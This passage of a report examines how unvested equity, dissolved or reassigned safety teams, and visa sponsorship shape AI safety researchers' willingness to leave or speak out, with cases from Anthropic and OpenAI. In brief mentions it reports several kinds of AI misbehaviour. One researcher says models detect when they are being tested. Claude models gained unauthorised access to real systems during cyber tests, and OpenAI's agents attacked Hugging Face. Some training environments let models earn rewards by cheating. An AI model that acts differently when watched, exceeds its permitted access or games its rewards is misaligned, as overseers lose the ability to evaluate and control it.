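| 24 months | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
| 36 months | $750,000 | $250,000 | $2,400,000 | $800,000 |

At the listing price, she would forfeit $1.6 million in unvested shares by leaving after two years. That is more than the whole grant was worth when she joined, even though the company has given her nothing extra. A rival hiring her at month six would have to offer $2.8 million just to replace her unvested shares.

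Her cost of leaving depends heavily on her start date, so two people doing the same work can face very different costs. Investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in May 2026, and a grant priced at that level would have grown only 1.4 times by the listing. An evaluator hired in December on a grant priced at $83 or more has gained nothing from the earlier rise, and her grant could lose value. The table also leaves out other ties to the employer, including visas, which Anthropic warns investors about in the filing.

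### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, four months after he joined. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text and other data. That made him a capability researcher, so a count of safety team members would not have included him.

In a post on X, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. The post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, when he told Axios that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests and that he had left two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said.

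Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next. He said models were improving faster and becoming harder to monitor, and that it was "just a daily fact" of his work that they detected when someone was testing them. He thought a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

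He gave his opinion of where the industry was heading, which a confidentiality agreement would not normally forbid. He did not accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing, although Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline. Several colleagues publicly supported his warning.

The headline said he gave up his equity, but how much he gave up is unclear because the size of his grant is not public. If his grant was $1 million, like the evaluator's, leaving at month four instead of month six cost him $125,000 at the original price. He would have lost the other $875,000 even if he had left at month six. Leaving early therefore cost him a fairly small additional amount and let him say that he had no stake in the company at all. Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

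Coxon still had a stake in OpenAI, his former employer and Anthropic's main rival. His warning was about the whole industry, so if investors had acted on it, that stake would have lost value too. He might still have profited if customers or investors had moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. The stake probably also made it easier for him to give up his Anthropic grant.

### Whether a stake keeps people quiet

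Coxon's remark about the valuation suggests that employees who hold equity can lose money by revealing a hazard even if the employer never retaliates. The evaluator in the first section had $2,000,000 of vested shares and $1,000,000 of unvested equity. If she revealed a hazard and the share price fell by 5 per cent, she would lose $150,000, which is more than her expected loss of $92,500 from retaliation while employed.

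It is unclear how often a safety warning would lower the share price. Two months after Coxon's post, Anthropic sold its shares for more than the $70 to $78 it had first sought. Some investors had cut their hopes for its valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion by mid-October, according to International Business Times UK, but there is no evidence that he was the reason. Anthropic itself had told investors that its models had behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), that was the first of the 88 risks in the filing. Investors have therefore already heard the general warning, but they might react much more strongly to news that only staff can supply, such as the company having ignored a particular failed test.

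Anthropic's founders seem to have thought that a financial interest could distort judgement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the company's directors, is intended to consist of "financially disinterested trustees", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company also planned to give employees other than the founders Class E shares, which carry a vote on certain limited matters but no economic rights. Employees' say on those matters would therefore not depend on the share price.

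Research on accounting fraud suggests that equity can discourage whistleblowing. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, examined stock options granted to employees below the executive level. Companies accused of misreporting their finances granted more of these options during the alleged misreporting than they did in other years, and more than similar companies that were not accused. Among the accused companies, those that granted more were less likely to face allegations from whistleblowers.

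This pattern fits the idea that managers used options to buy silence, but it doesn't prove it. The companies chose how many options to grant, and those that granted many may differ in other ways, such as growing faster or treating their staff better. The study also relies on misreporting that eventually came to light, so if options were very good at keeping people quiet, the data would be missing some of the cases where they worked best.

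The comparison with Anthropic is also imperfect because options differ in how much value they lose on bad news. Companies usually set the exercise price at the market price on the day of the grant, so a new option has no intrinsic value if the market price then falls by 20 per cent. If Anthropic's shares fell by the same percentage, from $83 to $66.40, an option with an exercise price of $2.89 would behave almost like an ordinary share, and its intrinsic value would drop by 21 per cent, from $80.11 to $63.51. Employees with new options could therefore lose a larger share of their holding's value from a modest fall than Anthropic's early staff could. But the sums at Anthropic are so large that even a modest percentage loss could exceed many years' salary.

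Accounting fraud is illegal, and exposing it contradicts the figures investors used to price the stock. A report that a safety team had too little time to test a model may describe something lawful, with no clear effect on profits. An employee considering such a report probably has less financial reason to stay silent, but also less legal protection for speaking.

### Money as a way out

Equity can also make it easier for staff to leave and speak out once they have sold it. An evaluator with $2 million in the bank can resign without another job to go to, pay her own lawyer and spend a year writing about what worries her. She no longer loses anything if the company's shares fall. Beth Barnes had sold all her OpenAI equity before the dispute over its exit terms, and Coxon could rely on equity from an earlier job.

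The two arguments apply to different stages of ownership. An employee who leaves before her equity vests loses it. After it vests but before she can sell it, she can leave and keep it, but she still depends on the share price. She is free of both constraints only once she sells. Most Anthropic staff were in the first two stages at the end of 2026. Even people with fully vested shares could sell only a tenth of them before the annual results.

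If cash makes staff freer to leave and to criticise the company, departures and public criticism should become more common after those results and again after May 2027. A rise in departures would be hard to interpret, because some newly rich staff will leave to travel or start companies without commenting on safety. Anthropic can also grant new unvested equity to the people it most wants to keep. After 30 June it approved about 91 million more RSUs, which it valued at $5.8 billion.

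People who leave with money can also pay others to do safety work. A former employee with several million dollars could support a small team of independent evaluators for a year or two, and several former employees together could start a new institute. This may be the best reply to the worry that rising equity values keep researchers away from non-profit work, since the gains can eventually fund that work.

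All seven of Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent of their shares, according to Mint. Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing, for about $280 million, and kept a stake that Business Today put at more than $18 billion. At that valuation, the seven would give away about $100 billion in total if they kept their pledges. They could do so without giving up control, because they jointly own one special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder keeps a say in that share until he or she has sold or given away more than 98 per cent of the stock held at the listing.

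Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had also individually pledged to donate shares worth billions of dollars. The company matches these gifts. For people with offer letters dated 17 May 2024 or later, it donates one non-voting share for every vested share they give, according to Protos. Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for matching the donations staff made in August 2026, which it paid in October with about 28 million shares.

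A pledge reduces an employee's personal interest in the share price, but her chosen charity still benefits when the price is high. If she plans to donate 10,000 shares at $83, the charity will receive $830,000 from her and a matching $830,000 from the company. A 10 per cent fall in the price would cost it $166,000. Someone who has promised her fortune to malaria prevention or AI safety research may mind that loss as much as one of her own, and may find silence easier to justify because the money isn't for her. If the match covers only current employees, resigning would also halve what the charity receives from her later donations.

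Gifts to safety research also create conflicts of interest. An evaluation institute that holds Anthropic shares, or depends on donors who do, has a financial reason to avoid damaging the company. It can reduce the conflict by selling donated shares immediately, where their terms allow, and by naming its donors, but it may still hesitate to offend donors who have more shares to give.

### Why companies pay in shares

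Equity gives ordinary staff in a large company almost no financial reason to work harder, so that incentive does not explain why companies grant it to them. On the broadest count of its shares, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the listing price, and an evaluator with a $1 million stake owned one part in 1.5 million. If she worked every weekend and raised the company's value by $1 million, her shares would gain 67 cents.

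In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (2005), Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer tested whether companies grant options broadly to motivate staff, to attract optimistic workers or to retain employees. They calculated whether option grants to middle managers were the right size for each purpose, and compared the kinds of companies that made broad grants with those that did not. They rejected the motivation theory but found that the data fitted both attraction and retention.

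Equity can be almost useless as an incentive to work harder and still matter a good deal to a potential whistleblower. An evaluator's extra weekends hardly affect the value of a $1.5 trillion company, but if she made one damaging disclosure, the share price might fall by several per cent, and her own holding would lose the same percentage.

The theory about attracting optimists helps to explain why Amodei reportedly worried that newcomers were joining for the money. People who expect a company's shares to rise place a higher value on its equity, so they are more likely to accept a job that pays in it. After several years of very large gains, a large grant would attract people who believe in the valuation as well as people who believe in the mission. Some candidates believe in both, and the company cannot easily tell the groups apart.

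Anthropic has reportedly asked job candidates about the possibility of its stock falling to zero. The question may put off someone who wants a quick fortune, and recruits learn from it that the company might one day put safety ahead of its share price. But candidates can guess the right answer and give it without giving anything up. An employee's behaviour when a large sum is about to vest reveals more. Coxon's early exit is evidence of this kind, although it may also have given the company a different reason to wonder about the people it had hired.

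Unvested equity tends to rise in value when rivals start paying more, whereas a fixed cash bonus stays the same. The enthusiasm for AI that leads Meta or OpenAI to make bigger offers also lifts Anthropic's share price, so staff who accept those offers give up more by leaving.

A fall in the share price would reduce the cost of leaving. Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10 per cent before the market opened on their second day, amid worries about sales by insiders and a wider fall in AI stocks. If they dropped to half the listing price, the evaluator would give up $1.4 million by leaving at month six, instead of $2.8 million. Rivals whose own shares had fallen might also offer less, but a government institute pays the same salary in a slump, so she would sacrifice much less pay by joining one than she would have before the fall.

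## Dissolved safety teams and reassigned staff

Unvested equity gives researchers a reason to stay at a company, but it does not keep them in safety work. Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams concerned with the long-term risks or purpose of AI. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI dissolved a fourth team, which assessed its models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report.

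Reassigning someone costs the employer little. Leaving would cost the hypothetical evaluator $725,000, and her equity keeps vesting if the company transfers her to a product team, so she will probably stay unless the safety work matters more to her than that sum. But after the transfer she stops seeing new test results, so over time she has less to object to or disclose.

### Superalignment and the promised computing power

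OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) also promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team needed a lot of computing power because some of its planned experiments involved training models, including deliberately misaligned ones to test whether its methods detected the misalignment.

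OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent of its computing power was less demanding than it sounds. It covered only computing power secured by July 2023, and the company could spread its contribution over four years. OpenAI also dedicated the computing power to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so the new team had no clear claim to all of it. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. It would have to provide 20, an average of five a year. If it secured another 900 units during the four years, those 20 units would be 2 per cent of the total.

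However, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. When he resigned in May 2024, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sutskever also left, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months into a four-year project. Fortune reported that the remaining members joined broader research efforts, and OpenAI said this would integrate their work more deeply with the rest of its research. John Schulman, the co-founder who led OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August.

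That same month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused OpenAI's exit agreement in the spring, told Fortune that nearly half of the company's long-term safety staff had left. He estimated that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and that about 16 remained. His estimate was based on what he knew of his former colleagues, not on company records, and it depends on which work counts as AGI safety. If he was right, the group shrank much faster than OpenAI as a whole, which lost about 18 per cent of a group of new hires each year, according to SignalFire.

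### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the wider world could handle AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI split the team up among other departments, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the politics of AI. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. He left partly because OpenAI constrained what he could publish. Keeping the team together would not have resolved that complaint, since OpenAI could have restricted his publications on any team.

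OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had disbanded the team in early 2026 and transferred its seven employees to other teams. Joshua Achiam, its leader, became "chief futurist" and resigned that July. The team promoted a mission rather than researching how to control models, so its closure is weak evidence about the fate of technical safety research, although Gizmodo and others have described it as the successor to Superalignment. The closure does fit a wider policy of spreading safety and mission work across OpenAI's research and product teams, which Çıtak (2026) noted at the time in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*.

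### The heads of Preparedness

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Three people have led it, each for less than a year.

| Head of Preparedness | Time in the post | Next job |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | 2023 to July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning at OpenAI |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
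| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Work at OpenAI on AI that improves itself |

OpenAI removed Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as head of Preparedness without a public announcement, days before several US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. A former senior employee told Obsolete that the removal was particularly alarming because Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Candela said he welcomed his own move because he had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to write code again. Outsiders who knew only that OpenAI had lost two heads of Preparedness in nine months might have assumed that both moves had the same cause.

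After Candela left the post, OpenAI divided the work among teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. In December 2025 it advertised for a new head to lead the technical strategy and carry out its rules on dangerous capabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It filled the post in February 2026 by hiring Scandinaro from Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

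OpenAI reorganised again in July. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems since 2024, announced that he was leaving, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

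The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company called the change streamlining, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). On 18 August a spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

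The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams are each responsible for one kind of risk. Scandinaro had moved to a narrower job. The remaining dispute is over whether OpenAI can still call the specialists a team when they share only a more senior manager.

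Madry left OpenAI in May 2026, saying he wanted to study how AI could change the economy. He returned in October to work on safety with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, at Pachocki's request. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), neither of them named his formal post. He may have considerable influence through Pachocki, but it would depend on their personal relationship and could disappear if either of them left.

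### Whether dispersed safety work has more influence

Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who defended the July merger by saying that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A central team may first see a model when it is almost ready for release, and managers can record its warnings and proceed anyway. An evaluator who sits with the engineers may get a fault fixed during training, when repairs take less work. Many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

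Critics answer that a dispersed team loses its budget, its manager and its standing to object. If a product team is short of computing power, its leader can take it from safety experiments without anyone outside the team noticing. The leader also influences the pay and promotion of the evaluators on the team, and usually wants the product released. No one below senior management sees the results for every kind of risk together, although a model's cyber and biological abilities might be more dangerous in combination.

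Preparedness lost less formal power than some critics imply when OpenAI divided its work, because it never had a veto. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff report their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, judges the safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The division creates a risk earlier in the process, because an evaluator may now have to write a damaging report about her own manager's model.

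Dispersal can also reduce the amount of safety work without anyone deciding to reduce it. If a company moves 20 full-time safety researchers into five product teams, and a year later each spends 40 per cent of their time on safety, the company gets the work of eight full-time safety researchers. The 20 researchers could still have more influence than they had as a central team if they prevent faults that the central team would have found too late. A head count alone cannot show which effect was larger, but a company's records could.

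| What to compare before and after the change | If safety gained influence | If safety lost influence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety experiments | Its share holds steady or grows | Product teams take some of it |
| Work of former team members a year later | Mostly safety | Mostly products |
| Start of dangerous-capability tests | Earlier in training | Close to release |
| Written objections | More of them change a model or a launch | Managers overrule more of them |
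| Faults found after release | Fewer serious ones | More serious ones |

Some of these measures are misleading on their own. The number of objections could fall because engineers repair faults sooner, or because evaluators have stopped complaining. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, though a spokesperson suggested this was not a fair description. Testing can become shorter because of pressure to release or because of better automation. A company could get a clearer answer by planting a known fault in a model and recording whether evaluators report it and how far up the organisation the report goes. It could repeat the exercise after a reorganisation.

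OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 gives its defenders some support. Shortly after the reported breakup of Preparedness, the company slowed work on a new model, Astra, because of its cyber abilities, and in September gave it the highest danger rating in the framework. Evidently, somebody could still stop work on a dangerous model. But the attack on Hugging Face had just made the risk impossible to ignore, and staff had learned the process under the old structure. A harder test would be whether OpenAI acts on an unwelcome result two or three years after the reorganisation, when no recent incident has drawn attention to the risk.

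Most of the people who have recently left are less confident. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October 2026. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not careful enough and needed safeguards closer to those of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. That same autumn, it fired three outspoken safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Evaluators who have watched a dismissal may hesitate to object, however their company organises its safety staff.

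OpenAI breaks up teams outside safety too. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that in November 2026 it dismantled its robotics team and divided the staff between research and product groups. OpenAI had concluded that its general models could handle robotics without a separate team, and Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests". At Google DeepMind, an engineer told Nolan that Google usually responded to poor performance with a huge reorganisation, setting new priorities and dividing computing power differently. A company that closes a safety team therefore need not have managers who are hostile to safety. But while robotics engineers can keep building robots in a product group, a safety evaluator there may have to oppose the people she works for.

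### When a team's head resigns

OpenAI closed two of its safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, after their leaders resigned. The resignations may have caused the closures, or the leaders may have left because they had already lost support inside the company. Leike's complaint about computing power supports the second explanation in Superalignment's case.

Other teams have continued after their heads left. Lilian Weng led OpenAI's safety systems before Heidecke, and when he announced his exit, the company named Jain interim head. The teams under her kept working, though Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

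Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the company on 9 February 2026. In a letter to colleagues, which he also published, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), so the letter does not show whether anyone had cut his team's resources or overruled its advice.

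His team's design is a compromise between a separate team and spreading the researchers across the company. Anthropic planned to keep them together under their own leader but have them work closely with the larger Safeguards organisation, which builds protections into products and maintains the rules for users. This would let the researchers learn quickly whether a protection worked in practice. Such a team is probably easier to keep going after its head leaves than one that relies mainly on a senior person's standing with the chief executive, because the Safeguards staff still need its results.

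### Anthropic's temporary transfers into security

Anthropic has also moved staff towards safety. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for completing tasks) to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features.

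Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The typical transfer therefore lasted about two or three months. Anthropic described the moves as the company's decision and did not say whether individuals could refuse. If all 150 engineers spent three months on the effort, it took about 38 person-years of work. They were roughly 3 per cent of Anthropic's 5,300 staff in September, and a larger share in April, when the company was smaller.

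The engineers and the security team reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, made internal services check each other's identity, and retired old infrastructure. These changes are lasting, and engineers with little background in AI safety can make them.

The effort missed the evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber tests. An outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. Anthropic denied that its internal security had contributed to the incidents, but conceded that it had largely relied on one layer of protection in such tests. Extra engineers are most useful against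 hazards that someone has already identified. Finding overlooked hazards may depend more on experienced evaluators, and a company cannot produce them by temporarily transferring product staff.

In a second project that spring, Anthropic froze its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for about a month. The people who had built each environment tested and repaired it, and it then had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again. The company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Builders know their tasks best, which supports Chen's case for putting safety work close to development. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, so a required review can still fail.

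### Scheduled rotation in auditing and banking

Some industries rotate staff on a schedule as a safeguard. Unlike in a reassignment, the rules set the date in advance and a successor takes over the post. Because the date is known beforehand, an employer cannot easily use rotation to remove someone who has just reported bad news.

Auditors are the best-studied example. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, the lead audit partner (the senior accountant in charge of checking a client's accounts) must hand over the audit of an American listed company after five years. Lawmakers feared that a partner who had worked with the same managers for too long would trust them too readily or avoid upsetting them. The audit firm can stay, so its files and junior staff preserve some of the knowledge.

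*Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Peter Carey and Roger Simnett, 2006) studied Australian companies from a time when rotation of audit partners was voluntary. Partners who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a troubled company might fail. There was no such pattern in one common measure of manipulated earnings, so a long tenure seemed to affect only some judgements.

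In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang measured quality more directly, using the corrections that Chinese auditors made to draft accounts before publication. They found more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The first-year increase suggests that newcomers notice things their predecessors missed, and the last-year increase suggests that people work more carefully when they know a colleague will soon look through their files.

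American evidence on rotation is less encouraging. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), by Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, used data from the US audit regulator and found that audit quality did not decline as partners served longer. There was also little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved audits. Audits took fewer hours as a partner's tenure lengthened, which implies that each new partner needs extra time to learn the client.

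Banks use compulsory leave for a similar purpose. American regulators have long recommended that employees in sensitive posts take at least two consecutive weeks off each year. Someone hiding losses or theft often has to alter records every few days, and a colleague covering the work may discover it. Jérôme Kerviel, the trader whose hidden positions cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008, had avoided taking holidays. The regular employee returns after two weeks, so the bank loses almost no expertise.

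### Rotation at AI developers

The nearest equivalent at an AI developer is the leadership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leaders serve one-year terms, to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had then led the group for about two months. A one-year term should have ended around February 2026, and she left the company that July. OpenAI's framework did not name the group's members, so outsiders could not use it to check whether a new leader took over on time.

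One year is much shorter than the five years that American audit partners serve. A new chair might spend much of it learning how earlier decisions were made, and safety has far fewer qualified candidates than accountancy. But models change so quickly that a chair may see several major releases in one term. The schedule also covers only the leadership, so it doesn't stop OpenAI from moving an evaluator the week after she submits an awkward report.

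Compulsory leave would suit evaluators better than frequent rotation. While an evaluator is away for two weeks each year, a colleague from another team could rerun her most important tests and review the warnings she had dismissed. This might have caught some of the warnings at Anthropic that were wrongly dismissed as false alarms. It would also reveal which tests only one person knows how to run, while that person still works at the company and can explain them.

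## Visa sponsorship and state limits on travel

A researcher whose company transfers her, or replaces her when her term ends, still works there. If the company dismisses her while she is in the United States on a work visa, she has at most 60 days to find another sponsor or another legal basis for staying. A colleague on the same visa who already has an offer from a rival can usually change jobs within a few weeks. Sponsorship may therefore do more to discourage researchers from speaking out than from changing employers. In China, according to press reports since 2025, officials decide whether some AI staff can travel abroad.

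### The H-1B and O-1 visas

The H-1B is a temporary visa for jobs that require specialised knowledge, and the employer has to apply for it. The employer first asks the Department of Labor to certify a labor condition application, which includes a promise to pay at least the usual wage for the work. It then files a petition for the worker with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). An approval lasts up to three years, and most people can hold the visa for no more than six. Congress caps new visas at roughly 85,000 a year. USCIS chooses among the applicants by lottery, which now gives better odds to higher-paid jobs.

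An H-1B worker who has already been counted against the cap does not normally go through the lottery again when she changes employer. The new employer files its own petition, and she can generally start work as soon as USCIS receives it, according to Mondaq's *DHS Proposes Eliminating 60-Day Grace Period For Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*. She does not need her old employer's consent, so the H-1B by itself does little to stop her from accepting a rival's offer.

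The H-1B cap can be a stronger barrier to changing jobs for staff at organisations that check AI developers than for the developers' own staff. Non-profit research organisations can sponsor H-1B workers outside the cap. An evaluator who got her first H-1B that way normally has to be selected in the lottery before she can move to a developer such as Anthropic, whereas a developer's employee can move to the non-profit at any time of year.

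The O-1 visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science and some other fields, and it suits a researcher with prizes or widely cited papers. It has no annual cap, and an employer can keep renewing it. But changing employers takes longer than on an H-1B, because an O-1 holder has to wait until USCIS approves the new petition, while an H-1B holder can start once USCIS has received it. For an extra fee, USCIS will respond to the petition in about three weeks.

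Holders of either visa may stay for up to 60 consecutive days after the job ends or until their authorised stay runs out, whichever comes first. They cannot take paid work during this grace period. According to the law firm Manifest Law, it covers people who quit as well as those who lose their jobs. Officials have discretion to shorten or refuse it.

### Dismissal compared with a planned move

In a hypothetical case, two evaluators at the same developer both have H-1B visas with more than a year left. On 3 December 2026, the developer dismisses one, and the other accepts a job at a rival.

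| Date | Dismissed evaluator | Colleague with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2026 | Her job and pay end | She accepts the offer and tells nobody at work |
| 4 December | Her 60 days begin | She keeps working while the rival's lawyers prepare a petition |
| 21 December | She is still interviewing | USCIS receives the petition, so she may change jobs |
| 4 January 2027 | She needs an offer by about now, to leave time for the paperwork | She resigns |
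| 5 January | She is still looking | She starts at the rival |
| 1 February | USCIS must have a new petition by today, or she has to leave the country | She has been in her new job for four weeks |

The colleague always has a sponsor, and her old employer need not know about the move until the rival has filed. Her main risk is that USCIS later rejects the petition, and she can reduce that risk by waiting for approval before she resigns.

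The dismissed evaluator has about a month, over Christmas, to find a new job, and she will have to explain to employers why she lost the last one. If the company dismissed her for criticising a release, she needs an employer willing to hire her despite that. She could also apply for visitor status, which may let her stay longer but not work, or move onto a spouse's visa. A claim for unlawful retaliation could take years, and bringing one would not extend her visa.

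The hypothetical evaluator in the first section had a 10 per cent chance of losing a right to stay that she valued at $500,000, regardless of how she left the company. For a visa holder, that chance depends heavily on how she leaves. Suppose it is 1 per cent if she leaves with another job offer and 30 per cent if the company dismisses her.

**Immigration cost of a planned move** = value of staying × chance that the transfer fails

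**Immigration cost of speaking while employed** = value of staying × chance of dismissal × chance of finding no sponsor in time

The planned move has an expected cost of $500,000 × 0.01, or $5,000. If she thinks speaking has a 10 per cent chance of getting her dismissed, its expected cost is $500,000 × 0.1 × 0.3, or $15,000. At a 50 per cent chance, it is $75,000. Speaking has a lower expected cost than the move only if she puts the chance of dismissal below about one in thirty, so a visa should do little to deter someone who trusts her employer from speaking.

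Resigning in protest without another job starts the same 60 days. An evaluator who wanted to spend six months writing about her concerns would probably have to do it from another country. But once she had left for good, no one could use her visa to pressure her.

In Britain, a noncompete can outlast a sponsored worker's permission to stay. When the sponsor of a Skilled Worker visa reports that a job has ended, the Home Office normally cuts the worker's permission to stay to 60 days. A Google DeepMind researcher on garden leave is usually unaffected, because she is still an employee. But if a six-month noncompete follows, her permission will run out long before she can join a rival. She would have to find a sponsor that does not compete with Google, or leave the country.

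### Waiting for a green card

A green card gives its holder permanent residence, so she no longer needs a sponsor and can work for almost anyone. Getting one through an employer usually takes three stages, and how much a worker loses by changing employers depends on which stage she has reached.

| Stage | What happens | If she changes employer |
|---|---|---|
| Labour certification, known as PERM | The employer advertises the job to show that no qualified American worker is available | The new employer has to start again |
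| Immigrant petition | USCIS checks that she and the job qualify | Before approval, she starts again. After it, the new employer normally repeats both stages, but she keeps her place in the queue |
| Application for permanent residence | USCIS decides whether to grant the green card | After 180 days of waiting, she can move to a similar job without starting again |

The queue exists because Congress limits how many green cards can go to people from any one country. Applicants born in India or China may wait many years between the second stage and the third. While they wait, they can usually keep renewing an H-1B beyond six years, but they still need a sponsor.

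An evaluator in the first stage therefore has something to lose by joining a rival. If her employer begins the process only after a year's service, she has another reason to stay that long, much as a vesting cliff would give her. People who can show extraordinary ability, or that their work is in the national interest, may file the immigrant petition themselves, so a famous scientist is probably less tied to a sponsor than a junior engineer.

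Research on ordinary employers supports the distinction between the visa and the green card. In *How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie used the National Survey of College Graduates to show that temporary visa holders and similar Americans changed jobs voluntarily at similar rates. But visa holders' job changes rose sharply when they obtained permanent residence, and Hunt and Xie inferred that waiting for it had reduced their mobility by about 20 per cent. They explained the similar overall rates by showing that visa holders were more often dissatisfied with their job's location and professional environment, and so would have moved more than Americans without the restriction.

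A 20 per cent reduction is modest. SignalFire's data implied that OpenAI lost about 18 per cent of a group of new hires each year. If all of those exits were voluntary and waiting for a green card cut the rate by a fifth, about 14 per cent of those waiting would leave each year.

In *Inter-firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers* (2017), Briggs Depew, Peter Norlander and Todd Sørensen studied personnel records from six large Indian information technology firms operating in the United States, employers that critics have often accused of trapping guest workers. They found significant movement to other firms, which varied with pay and the state of the economy. More workers left the country when unemployment was high. This fits the example of the two evaluators, since a visa holder can move fairly freely while other employers are hiring but may have to go home when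 they are not.

AI researchers get more outside offers than the staff of outsourcing firms and are more likely to qualify for an O-1 or to petition for themselves, so visas probably restrict their moves even less. But both papers measured job changes, and an employee who is free to move may still be afraid to object. A visa's effect on speech could therefore be larger than its effect on mobility, but data on job changes can't show whether it is.

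### The law in December 2026

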